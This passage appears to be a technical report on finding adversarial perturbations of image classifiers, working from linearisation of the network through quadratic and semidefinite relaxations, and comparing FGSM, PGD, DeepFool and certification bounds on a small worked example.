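# Searching for adversarial inputs by linearising a neural network and solving a semidefinite program

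## The attack as an optimisation problem, and what it means to relax one

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a neural network that produces a large change in the output. In a common example, changing a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small to see makes a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. Attackers look for such perturbations, as do developers who want to know how easily their system breaks. The search is an optimisation problem that is usually too hard to solve exactly for networks of practical size.

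One way round the difficulty is to replace the network with its linear approximation at the input, which leaves a problem in quadratic expressions of the perturbation. That problem is often still hard, so the attacker replaces it with a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem over matrices that standard software can solve, and then converts the resulting matrix back into a perturbation. No single paper seems to contain the whole method. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) carries out the linearisation, derives the quadratic problem and suggests semidefinite programming as a way to approximate it. The nuclear-norm term often added to the SDP, in the hope of a solution closer to a usable attack, comes from separate work on recovering low-rank matrices. Every stage changes the problem, and only some of the changes preserve a guarantee about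 the original network. The difference is easy to miss because people call both kinds of change "relaxation".

### Perturbation, budget and margin

A network here is a function $f$ that maps a vector $x$ of inputs, such as pixel values, to a vector of outputs. A classifier outputs one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The attacker feeds the network $x+\eta$ instead of $x$, where $\eta$ is a perturbation.

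The perturbation needs a size limit, since any picture turns into any other if enough pixels change. Ideally the limit would be human perception, and Balda and colleagues first write it that way: an "oracle" classifier stands for the naked eye, and the perturbed input must keep its original class there. Nobody can write down the oracle's scores, so they substitute a bound $\|\eta\|_p \le \varepsilon$ on a norm of the perturbation, where $\varepsilon$ is the budget. Three norms are common:

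- $\ell_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries.
- $\ell_2$ is ordinary Euclidean length.
- $\ell_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of any entry.

The perturbation $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$ has $\ell_1$ norm 0.3, $\ell_2$ norm about 0.173 and $\ell_\infty$ norm 0.1. An $\ell_\infty$ budget limits the change to each pixel separately, while an $\ell_1$ budget limits the total absolute change across all pixels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) motivated the $\ell_\infty$ budget with image formats. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not change its output when every entry of $\eta$ is smaller than that.

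The attacker also needs a measure of success. If $k$ is the correct class, the margin is

$$L(x,\eta) = f_k(x+\eta) - \max_{l \ne k} f_l(x+\eta),$$

the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other. Scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.3, with the first class correct, give a margin of 0.5. The attack succeeds when the margin turns negative.

### Two forms of the search

The attacker can fix the budget and look for the largest effect, or fix the effect and look for the smallest perturbation that achieves it:

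$$\min_{\eta}\; L(x,\eta) \;\text{ subject to }\; \|\eta\|_p \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_{\eta}\; \|\eta\|_p \;\text{ subject to }\; L(x,\eta) \le 0.$$

(The constraint on the right only requires reaching the boundary, where the margin is zero; any further step across it changes the class.) *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of attack methods, calls these fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. A fixed-budget attack keeps the perturbation small but may not change the class, while a minimum-norm attack is meant to change the class but may need a plainly visible perturbation.

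The choice of $\varepsilon$ can change how defences rank against each other. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked published defences by the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack, then varied the budget. On the image set CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places under $\ell_2$. On ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places under $\ell_\infty$. The researchers therefore prefer minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest distance at which each input is misclassified, because those distances give the whole curve of robustness against budget at once. The semidefinite method nonetheless starts most naturally from the fixed-budget form.

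Some networks have no classes, for instance one that colours grey photographs, and then no margin exists. Balda and colleagues have the attacker maximise the squared distance between the network's output and the correct output. The attacker rarely knows the correct output, so they assume that the network's own unperturbed output is close to it. The goal becomes the squared change in the output,

$$\max_{\eta}\; \|f(x+\eta) - f(x)\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\eta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

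A large change of this kind does not necessarily alter a classifier's label, because the scores may move away from the boundary between classes.

### The running example

A network with three inputs and two outputs is enough to show what each stage costs. Let $f(x) = \tanh(Jx)$, where $\tanh$ acts on each entry separately and squashes it into the range from −1 to 1, and

$$J = \sqrt{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\[2pt] 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

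The attack starts from $x = 0$ with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Since $\tanh$ has slope 1 at zero, $J$ is also the network's Jacobian there, the matrix of first derivatives of outputs with respect to inputs. The unperturbed output is zero, so the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\eta}\; \|\tanh(J\eta)\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad |\eta_i| \le 0.1 \text{ for } i = 1,2,3 .$$

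The three columns of $J$ have equal length and point 120 degrees apart, which gives

$$J^{\top}J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1\\ -1 & 2 & -1\\ -1 & -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is the Laplacian of a triangle, with each corner's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each edge. The triangle is a familiar test case for the maximum cut problem, which is to split the corners of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. According to *Optimal solution ranks in the Max-Cut semidefinite relaxation* (2026), the semidefinite version of that problem on a triangle has a single optimum, a matrix of rank two. A rank-one optimum would have corresponded to an actual split. An example with this structure should therefore show why it is difficult to get from a matrix back to a perturbation.

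### Why the exact problem is hard

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Laurent and Vallentin (2012) write in *Semidefinite Optimization* that such sets "do not have holes or dips". An optimisation problem is convex if it maximises a dome-shaped function, or minimises a bowl-shaped one, over a convex set. Any local optimum of a convex problem is also a global optimum, so a method that keeps improving its answer cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the global one.

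All three budgets define convex sets, but the objective is not concave, as the running example shows. The perturbations $(0.1, 0, 0)$ and $(-0.1, 0, 0)$ each produce a squared output change of about 0.0197, while the zero perturbation halfway between them produces no change. A concave function cannot be lower at the midpoint than at both endpoints. In the minimum-norm form, the constraint is not convex for the same reason, since the set of perturbations with an effect of at least 0.0197 contains both of these perturbations but not their midpoint.

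Non-convexity alone does not make a problem intractable. *General Heuristics for Nonconvex Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programming* (Park and Boyd, 2017) lists several non-convex quadratic problems that can be solved exactly and efficiently, including every one with a single constraint. The evidence of real difficulty comes from complexity theory, and most of it concerns ReLU networks, whose units output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that even approximating such a network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it in polynomial time on every instance. A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions of its input space, so one can find the maximum by checking each region. With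 $d$ inputs, $\ell$ layers and $n$ units per layer, this takes time $n^{(\ell-1)d}$, up to a polynomial factor. The same paper shows that, under a standard complexity assumption, no method is essentially faster in general.

The running example uses $\tanh$, which is smooth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) states that smooth networks are at least as hard as ReLU ones because their constraints are transcendental. This is a reason to expect hardness, but not a proof. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that approximating the worst-case output to within a fixed additive error is NP-hard for ReLU networks only four units wide that run repeatedly on their own output. It also extends the hardness of verification, in a version that tolerates small numerical errors, to the common smooth activations at width six. These results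 concern how the effort grows with size, so they don't imply that a three-input example is hard.

### Attacks bound from below, certificates from above

Any perturbation within the budget shows that the worst case is at least as bad as that perturbation's effect. In the running example, the perturbation $(0.1, 0, 0)$ proves that the true optimum is at least 0.0197. An attack therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case, and a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust, because a better attack may exist. Scionis and colleagues make this point about AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks run in sequence. When a model survives it, the result doesn't show whether the model is strong or the attack is weak. Their remedy is to run a large pool of attacks and keep the best perturbation for each input. This tightens the estimate, but they measure each attack against the best in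 the pool, and the gap between that best and the true worst case remains unknown.

A certificate works from the other side. It is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the network's decision, and the usual way to get one is an upper bound on the worst case. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, set out the logic as a chain of inequalities. They measure the score of a wrong class minus that of the correct one, the opposite sign to the margin above, so that an attack succeeds when the quantity is positive. Then

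$$\text{value of any attack} \;\le\; \text{value of the best attack} \;\le\; \text{value of the SDP}.$$

If the right-hand end is negative for every wrong class, no attack, known or unknown, can succeed. If it is positive for any wrong class, a successful attack may or may not exist, because the bound may be loose.

In the minimum-norm form, the upper and lower bounds swap roles. The length of any successful perturbation is an upper bound on the shortest successful length, and a certificate gives a lower bound, a radius within which no perturbation succeeds.

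Verification software divides similarly into complete and incomplete verifiers. Complete verifiers settle every case but need exponential time in the worst case. Incomplete verifiers solve a convex problem instead, which, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes, is faster but gives looser bounds.

### Positive semidefinite matrices

The SDP searches over symmetric matrices, so a few facts about them come first. A symmetric matrix $A$ is positive semidefinite if $v^{\top}Av \ge 0$ for every vector $v$, or equivalently if it has no negative eigenvalue. Its rank is the number of non-zero eigenvalues, and its trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues. Three small matrices show the possibilities:

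$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix on the left has eigenvalues 3 and 1, so it is positive semidefinite with rank two and trace 4. The middle one has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so it is positive semidefinite with rank one. The one on the right has eigenvalues 3 and −1, so it is not positive semidefinite; for example, $v = (1,-1)$ gives $v^{\top}Av = -2$. In the 2×2 case, it is enough to check that the diagonal entries and the determinant are all non-negative.

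Rank one matters because it marks the matrices that come from a single perturbation. Multiplying a non-zero column vector $\eta$ by its own transpose gives $\eta\eta^{\top}$, which has rank one, is positive semidefinite, and has trace $\|\eta\|_2^2$. The middle matrix above is $\eta\eta^{\top}$ for $\eta = (1,1)$. For $\eta = (1,-1)$ the product has −1 off the diagonal, and the average of the two is

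$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The result has rank two, and no vector $\eta$ produces it, because both entries of $\eta$ would have to be 1 or −1 while their product was zero. So the rank-one matrices do not form a convex set. The positive semidefinite matrices do, since averaging two of them averages two non-negative values of $v^{\top}Av$. Laurent and Vallentin state that every positive semidefinite matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices $\eta\eta^{\top}$. In this sense, a matrix of higher rank is a blend of several perturbations.

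### Approximation and relaxation

A relaxation of a maximisation problem keeps every allowed solution, may admit others, and never scores an original solution lower than before. Its optimum therefore cannot fall below the true one. The standard example is dropping a rank constraint. MOSEK's chapter *Semidefinite optimization* shows this for a problem with yes-or-no variables. Without the condition that the matrix has rank one, the set of allowed matrices grows, the problem becomes convex, and its optimum bounds the original one. If the relaxed solution has rank one, it also solves the original problem. In certification, the same rule applies to the values inside a network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that a relaxation must include every activation a real input could produce, though it may also include others.

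Unlike a relaxation, a linear approximation of a network does not guarantee an upper bound on how much an attack can change the output. Take a single $\tanh$ unit whose input may move by 0.1 in either direction. At an input of zero, the approximation predicts a largest output change of 0.1, slightly above the true value of 0.0997. At an input of −1, it predicts 0.0420, which is below the true value of 0.0453. The slope alone doesn't show whether the prediction is too high or too low. The error can be far larger. Raghunathan and colleagues describe defences that train a network to have small gradients at the training points, which produces sharp curvature nearby. An attack based on the local gradient then misses large changes that a better attack finds.

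Balda and colleagues use the term "gradient and norm relaxations" when they linearise. This report uses "relaxation" more strictly, and in that sense their linear step is an approximation rather than a relaxation, because an upper bound on the linearised problem need not be an upper bound for the network.

For the running example, then, four numbers need comparing:

- The true optimum is the largest value of $\|\tanh(J\eta)\|_2^2$ within the budget.
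- The linearised optimum is the largest value of $\|J\eta\|_2^2$ within the same budget.
- The SDP optimum is the value of the linearised problem after it has lost its rank constraint.
- The recovered value is what the real network gives, $\|\tanh(J\hat\eta)\|_2^2$, for the perturbation $\hat\eta$ that the attacker extracts from the SDP's matrix.

Two inequalities hold for any network. The recovered value cannot exceed the true optimum as long as $\hat\eta$ respects the budget, and the linearised optimum cannot exceed the SDP optimum. In general, no inequality links the first pair to the second. In the running example, $|\tanh z| \le |z|$ for every $z$, so the true optimum is at most the linearised one, which puts all four values in order. This inequality comes from linearising $\tanh$ at zero, and the attacker has to know it separately.

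## Replacing the network with its linear approximation

Near the input $x$, a smooth network behaves almost like a linear function, and the attacker can work with that function instead:

$$f(x+\eta) \approx f(x) + J\eta .$$

In the running example, $J$ was easy to read off because the network has one layer and both $\tanh$ units are at their steepest point. In a deeper network, $J$ is a product with two factors per layer.

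### The Jacobian, layer by layer

Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, derive the product by following a perturbation through the network. Layer $l$ multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W^{(l)}$, adds a bias $b^{(l)}$ and applies an activation function $\phi$ to each entry:

$$x^{(l)} = \phi\big(W^{(l)}x^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\big).$$

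If the layer's input shifts by $\Delta x^{(l-1)}$, the quantity inside the activation shifts by exactly $W^{(l)}\Delta x^{(l-1)}$. The activation's output then shifts, to first order, by that amount times its slope at the unperturbed value. Since $\phi$ acts on each entry separately, the slopes fit into a diagonal matrix $D^{(l)}$, and

$$\Delta x^{(l)} \approx D^{(l)}W^{(l)}\Delta x^{(l-1)}, \qquad D^{(l)} = \mathrm{Diag}\big(\phi'(W^{(l)}x^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)})\big).$$

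Applying this to all $L$ layers in turn gives

$$J = D^{(L)}W^{(L)}\,D^{(L-1)}W^{(L-1)}\cdots D^{(1)}W^{(1)} .$$

The weights already act linearly, so the only approximation is in the matrices $D^{(l)}$, which fix the slopes at their values for the unperturbed input. In a ReLU network each slope is 1 or 0, so $D^{(l)}$ shows which units are on. At zero, where ReLU has no derivative, Balda and colleagues suggest using a subderivative (any slope between 0 and 1). In the running example, $D$ is the identity. If the input fed 1 instead of 0 into the first unit, that unit's slope would be 0.42, and the first row of the Jacobian would be scaled by the same factor.

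### A linear margin needs no semidefinite program

For a classifier, the attacker cares about one number, the margin. Let $g$ be the gradient of the margin with respect to $\eta$, taken at $\eta = 0$. If class $l$ is the runner-up, $g$ is row $k$ of $J$ minus row $l$, and one backward pass through the network computes it without ever forming $J$. The linearised fixed-budget attack is then

$$\min_{\eta}\; L(x,0) + g^{\top}\eta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\eta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

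This is a linear function over a convex set, so the problem is already convex. It also has a closed-form solution. Hölder's inequality states that $|g^{\top}\eta| \le \|g\|_q\|\eta\|_p$ when $1/p + 1/q = 1$; the norm with exponent $q$ is the dual of the one with exponent $p$. So no perturbation within the budget lowers the linearised margin by more than $\varepsilon\|g\|_q$. The solution that Balda and colleagues give lowers it by exactly that much:

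$$\eta = -\varepsilon\,\frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)\odot|g|^{q-1}}{\|g\|_q^{\,q-1}},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. For the three common budgets it works out as follows:

- Under $\ell_\infty$, every entry moves by the full $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its gradient, and the margin falls by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$.
- Under $\ell_2$, the perturbation points straight against the gradient, and the margin falls by $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$.
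- Under $\ell_1$ (a limiting case of the formula), the whole budget goes on the entry with the largest gradient, and the margin falls by $\varepsilon\|g\|_\infty$.

The class ranked third may be easier to reach than the runner-up, so the attacker can solve one linear problem per wrong class and keep the best answer. Extra convex constraints, such as keeping pixel values in their valid range, may rule out the closed-form solution, but the problem stays convex. A semidefinite program would add nothing in either case. It becomes relevant for attacks on regression outputs, where the squared output change has zero gradient at $\eta = 0$, so the first useful approximation is quadratic.

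Whether the linearised attack can succeed depends on a single comparison. If

$$\varepsilon\,\|g\|_q < L(x,0),$$

no perturbation within the budget brings the linearised margin down to zero, and the attack is infeasible. Balda and colleagues read the ratio $L(x,0)/\|g\|_q$ as the smallest norm an adversarial perturbation must have. That is true of the linear model. It isn't a certificate for the network, whose gradient can grow as the input moves away from $x$; a proof would need a bound on the gradient over the whole budget.

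The running example becomes a classifier if we treat its two outputs as class scores and add 0.3 to the first. At $x = 0$, the first class then leads by a margin of 0.3. The gradient of the margin is $g \approx (1.41, -1.93, 0.52)$, with $\|g\|_1 \approx 3.86$, $\|g\|_2 \approx 2.45$ and $\|g\|_\infty \approx 1.93$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the margin can fall by 0.386 under $\ell_\infty$, 0.245 under $\ell_2$ and 0.193 under $\ell_1$, so only the $\ell_\infty$ attack is feasible. Its perturbation is $(-0.1, 0.1, -0.1)$. The linear model predicts a margin of −0.086 and the real network gives −0.081, so the attack works, though slightly less well than predicted.

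### Familiar attacks as special cases

Several well-known attacks solve this linear problem for different functions. Goodfellow and colleagues linearised the training loss, which the attacker wants to increase, under an $\ell_\infty$ constraint of size $\varepsilon$. The solution is to perturb the input by $\varepsilon$ times the sign of the loss gradient, which they called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). This solution is exact for logistic regression, because the loss is an increasing function of a linear score. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the score moves by $\varepsilon m n$, so when $n$ is large, invisible changes to the inputs can add up to a large change in the score.

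From this they argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, a view that later work has disputed. One step along the signs of the gradient, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, made a network misclassify 89.4% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test set, and a step of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15% on CIFAR-10. These results show that the signs of the gradient give a good direction for an attack. They are weaker evidence that the linear model predicts the size of the effect, since an attack can succeed even when that prediction is very inaccurate.

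The minimum-norm version looks for the smallest perturbation that brings the linearised margin to zero. Its solution points the same way as before and differs only in length:

$$\eta = -\frac{L(x,0)}{\|g\|_q^{\,q}}\;\mathrm{sign}(g)\odot|g|^{q-1}.$$

(Balda and colleagues print the formula with the exponent $q-1$ in the denominator, which in general does not bring the linearised margin to zero.) *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this step in an iterative attack. At each iteration, it linearises the classifier at the current point, finds the wrong class whose linearised boundary is nearest, and steps to that boundary. It stops when the real network's predicted class changes.

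The running example shows why the check matters. Under $\ell_\infty$ the smallest linearised attack moves each entry by $0.3/3.86 \approx 0.0776$, but the real margin at the perturbed input is still positive, at about 0.003, so the attack fails. DeepFool lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to correct for such cases, which is enough here to make the margin negative, at −0.003.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the fixed-budget step instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

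$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla C(x^{t}))\big),$$

where $C$ is the training loss, $\alpha$ a step size and $\Pi$ the projection back onto the allowed set. They started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, although the points themselves lay far apart. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better, while conceding that isolated higher maxima might exist. PGD has since become the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

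The table adds the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start, and the two attacks that Balda and colleagues derived themselves.

| Attack | Function linearised | What stays fixed | Repeated | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | training loss | budget | no | no |
| Basic iterative method | training loss | budget | yes | no |
| PGD | training loss | budget | yes | yes |
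| DeepFool | margin over the nearest class | change of class | yes | no |
| Algorithm 1 | margin | budget | no | no |
| Algorithm 1-T | margin | budget | yes, $T$ times | optional |

### How wrong the linear model can be

Suppose the Jacobian is Lipschitz with constant $\beta$, so that $\|J(x+\eta) - J(x)\| \le \beta\|\eta\|$ in the Euclidean norm. The true change in the output is the integral of $J(x+t\eta)\eta$ as $t$ runs from 0 to 1, and the linear model replaces $J(x+t\eta)$ with $J(x)$ throughout. The difference is at most

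$$\|f(x+\eta) - f(x) - J\eta\| \;\le\; \int_0^1 \beta t\,\|\eta\|^2\,dt \;=\; \frac{\beta}{2}\|\eta\|^2 .$$

An attacker who knew $\beta$ could add this term to the linear prediction to get an upper bound on the output change. In the running example, the slope of $\tanh$ never changes faster than 0.77 per unit and each row of $J$ has length $\sqrt3$, so $\beta$ is at most about 2.31. The longest perturbation in the budget has $\|\eta\|^2 = 0.03$, so the bound on the error is 0.035. The actual error for $(-0.1, 0.1, -0.1)$ is 0.005. Most of the gap comes from the choice of input, because the bound assumes the maximum curvature everywhere and the curvature of $\tanh$ is zero at zero.

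High dimension weakens the error bound under an $\ell_\infty$ budget. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* that a perturbation that moves each of $d$ entries by $\varepsilon$ has Euclidean length $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. With the common budget of 8/255, $\|\eta\|^2$ is about 3 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 entries, and about 148 for an ImageNet image with roughly 150,000. So a change that is invisible at every pixel may still be far too long for the error bound to be useful. Mądry and colleagues saw signs of this in practice. As the budget grew, the perturbations that PGD found became less correlated with the gradient at $x$, and some had a negative inner product with it.

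The bound doesn't apply to a ReLU network, because the network's Jacobian jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. The linear model is exact within one activation region, where no unit switches, but can fail completely outside it. For example, the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 0.05)$ has zero slope at $t = 0$, so the linear model predicts no response to any step, and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. But a step of 0.1 raises the output to 0.05. The linear model understates the change here, whereas it overstates the change for $\tanh$ at zero.

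Balda and colleagues note a related limitation. A perturbation in the null space of $J$ has no first-order effect, so higher-order terms may be necessary. This is harmless in the running example because the null space consists of multiples of $(1,1,1)$, and such perturbations don't change the real network's output either. A deeper network's output might change under perturbations in the null space of its $J$.

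A more useful test than curvature alone compares it with the gradient. Mehouachi and Jabari assume that the loss is convex within the budget, which they saw emerge during training on CIFAR-10, so that the best perturbation lies on the budget's boundary. For $\ell_2$ it then satisfies a fixed-point equation: $\eta$ equals $\varepsilon$ times the normalised loss gradient at $x + \eta$, not at $x$. The one-step linear attack is the first iteration of that equation, starting from zero. They show that the iteration converges if

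$$K = \frac{2\varepsilon\,\|\nabla^2 C\|}{\|\nabla C(x)\|_2} < 1 ,$$

where $\nabla^2 C$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. On this account, a single step is a good substitute for the full search when the budget and the curvature are small relative to the gradient. A nearly flat loss is therefore a bad sign for the attacker's approximation, even if the curvature is modest.

### One step against many in 2018

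Balda and colleagues tested the linearised margin on two networks for MNIST (one fully connected, one convolutional) and two for CIFAR-10. They measured the fooling ratio, the share of correctly classified images that an attack makes the network misclassify, over a range of $\ell_\infty$ budgets. Algorithm 1 takes a single linear step on the margin. Algorithm 1-T splits the budget into $T$ steps of size $\varepsilon/T$ and linearises again before each. They compared both with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, random $\pm\varepsilon$ noise and a variant that needs less computation because it lowers only the correct class's score.

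Algorithm 1 beat FGSM, which suggests that the margin is a better function to linearise than the training loss. The variant that needs less computation was competitive with FGSM. Repetition helped, and Algorithm 1-T did better than both DeepFool and PGD. But for one network on each dataset, the gap between iterated and one-step attacks was not always significant, so the linear model must have been fairly accurate there across much of the perturbation budget. The networks had no defences, so the results are weak evidence about networks trained to resist attack. Balda and colleagues thought PGD might remain the better choice for adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked inputs.

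They also compared three measures of robustness, all under $\ell_\infty$. The first, $\hat\rho_1$, is the average size of DeepFool's perturbation divided by the norm of the input. The second, $\hat\rho_2$, is the average of $L(x,0)/\|g\|_q$, the distance to the boundary estimated from one linear step, and is not divided by the norm of the input. The third, shown in the last column, is the budget at which DeepFool fools the network on more than 99% of images.

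| Network | Test error | $\hat\rho_1$ | $\hat\rho_2$ | $\varepsilon$ for >99% fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.076 |
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 0.9% | 0.077 | 0.061 | 0.164 |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 13.8% | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| DenseNet (CIFAR-10) | 5.2% | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

All three measures put the networks in the same order, so the one-step estimate is good enough for ranking these four. The values in the two columns are not strictly comparable, because only $\hat\rho_1$ involves dividing by the input's norm. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and most images contain a nearly saturated pixel, the $\ell_\infty$ norm of an input is close to 1 and the division changes little. In that case, the one-step estimate of the distance to the CIFAR-10 boundaries is about a third of the distance DeepFool needed. This is probably because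 the margin falls more slowly than its initial gradient predicts, but some of the gap may arise because DeepFool's perturbations are not minimal.

### Linearising again, and adding curvature

There was already strong evidence for repeating the linearisation in 2015. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations were about five times smaller than FGSM's on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and more than ten times smaller on ImageNet. On some datasets FGSM could not fool every image even with a very large $\varepsilon$, because moving further in a fixed direction does not help if the direction is wrong. They describe DeepFool as a form of Newton's method for finding where the margin is zero, and say that it is greedy and not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

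For ReLU networks, Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Generation of Low Distortion Adversarial Attacks via Convex Programming*, record which units are on at the current image and hold that pattern fixed, which makes the network linear. They then solve a convex problem to find the image closest to the original that the linear network assigns to a chosen wrong class. They recompute the pattern at the new image and repeat, penalising large moves and raising the penalty if the procedure fails to converge. Once the pattern stops changing, the linear network and the real one agree at the solution, so the attack is certain to work on the real network. It may not be the smallest such attack, because a smaller one may exist under a pattern the procedure never tried.

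All 4,500 targeted attacks on each dataset succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the average $\ell_\infty$ perturbation was 18% smaller than that of the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong gradient-based method. Under $\ell_2$, the two averages were almost equal (0.645 against 0.648). The test used a small network with only about 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

An attacker can also model the curvature directly. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks via Sequential Quadratic Programming*, begin with about 2,000 iterations that linearise the constraint on the class, then refine the result with around 20 that use second derivatives. In their tests, curvature information gave little advantage over many well-chosen linear steps. On an ordinarily trained MNIST network, the median $\ell_2$ perturbation was 1.22, against 1.24 for ALMA, the best of the four first-order attacks they compared it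 with. On two adversarially trained networks, ALMA's median was smaller, at 2.48 against 2.53 and 1.44 against 1.55. Beuzeville and colleagues estimate that computing one full Hessian takes as much work as one forward and one backward pass per input pixel. On one of the adversarially trained networks, their attack needed roughly 18,000 forward and 36,000 backward passes per image, while ALMA needed 4,000 of each.

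### When the gradient misleads

Repeated linearisation still depends on gradients that point towards a successful perturbation. With gradient masking they don't, even though such perturbations exist nearby, as with the small-gradient defences that Raghunathan and colleagues describe. Balda and colleagues report that attacks by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got past seven of the nine uncertified defences at a 2018 machine-learning conference that had been claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network.

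Masking also appears by accident when developers train against FGSM to save time. Partway through training, the network may become immune to the one-step attack but lose nearly all resistance to PGD, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked this failure on CIFAR-10 by saving the network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the one-step attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00, meaning the two had become orthogonal. Accuracy on the broken network was still 86% under a weak three-step PGD, so an iterative attack can also miss the failure if it takes too few steps.

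The failure also occurs on larger images. In Mehouachi and Jabari's ImageNet comparison, a network trained with FGSM kept 38.21% accuracy under 50-step PGD at a budget of 2/255, but only 0.08% at 6/255.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, tie the collapse to the loss of local linearity. Early in training the loss around an image was roughly linear, and FGSM and PGD gave similar accuracies. After the collapse, FGSM accuracy swung with the step size, dropping sharply at 2/255 and staying unexpectedly high at 6/255, which could not happen if the loss were linear along that direction. As a warning signal they use the cosine between the loss gradients at the start and the end of the attack step. In a linear loss the two gradients are identical and the cosine is 1. For a small step of size $\alpha$ in direction $v$, they show that

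$$1 - \cos \;\approx\; \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\Big\|\Big(\frac{Hv}{\|g\|}\Big)_{\!\perp}\Big\|^2 ,$$

where $g$ and $H$ are now the gradient and second-derivative matrix of the loss, and $\perp$ keeps the part at right angles to $g$. This is again curvature relative to the gradient, as in the constant $K$. In one run the cosine began to fall about 50 batches before the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated. The measurement is almost free during training, since both gradients are already part of it.

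Researchers disagree about why linearity breaks down. Pan attributes the collapse to the weights drifting along directions that barely affect the training loss. Moving from a robust average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed that loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed 69–77% of the robustness. Mehouachi and Jabari attribute the collapse to gradients that concentrate in a few pixels. This fits the error bound well, because an $\ell_\infty$ step moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, and pixels with almost no gradient lengthen the perturbation without adding to its predicted effect. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the failure to a backdoor, in which the network overfits to the training attack as a trigger. Each group has a remedy that works in its own experiments, but because remedies as different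 as resetting the weights, changing the norm and varying the step size all help, their success does little to decide between the explanations.

The semidefinite method computes its Jacobian at the same point where FGSM computes its gradient, so gradient masking can lead both methods to poor perturbations, whatever its cause. Solving the linearised problem more accurately would not help. An attacker can linearise at several random points near $x$, as PGD does with its random starts, and should in any case test the resulting perturbation on the real network.

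## The quadratic problem that the linear approximation produces

The linearised margin attack has a closed-form solution because the margin is a single number. An attacker who wants to spoil a whole output, such as every pixel that a colouring network produces, has no single direction to push in. The obvious quantity to maximise is the length of the output change. The linear model predicts a change of $J\eta$, so the problem becomes

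$$\max_{\eta}\; \|J\eta\|_2^2 = \eta^{\top}J^{\top}J\,\eta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\eta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

The matrix $Q = J^{\top}J$ is positive semidefinite, so the attacker has to maximise a convex function, which is hard in general. But when the network has a single output, $J$ is one row and the objective is the square of a linear function, so the closed-form linear attack solves the problem.

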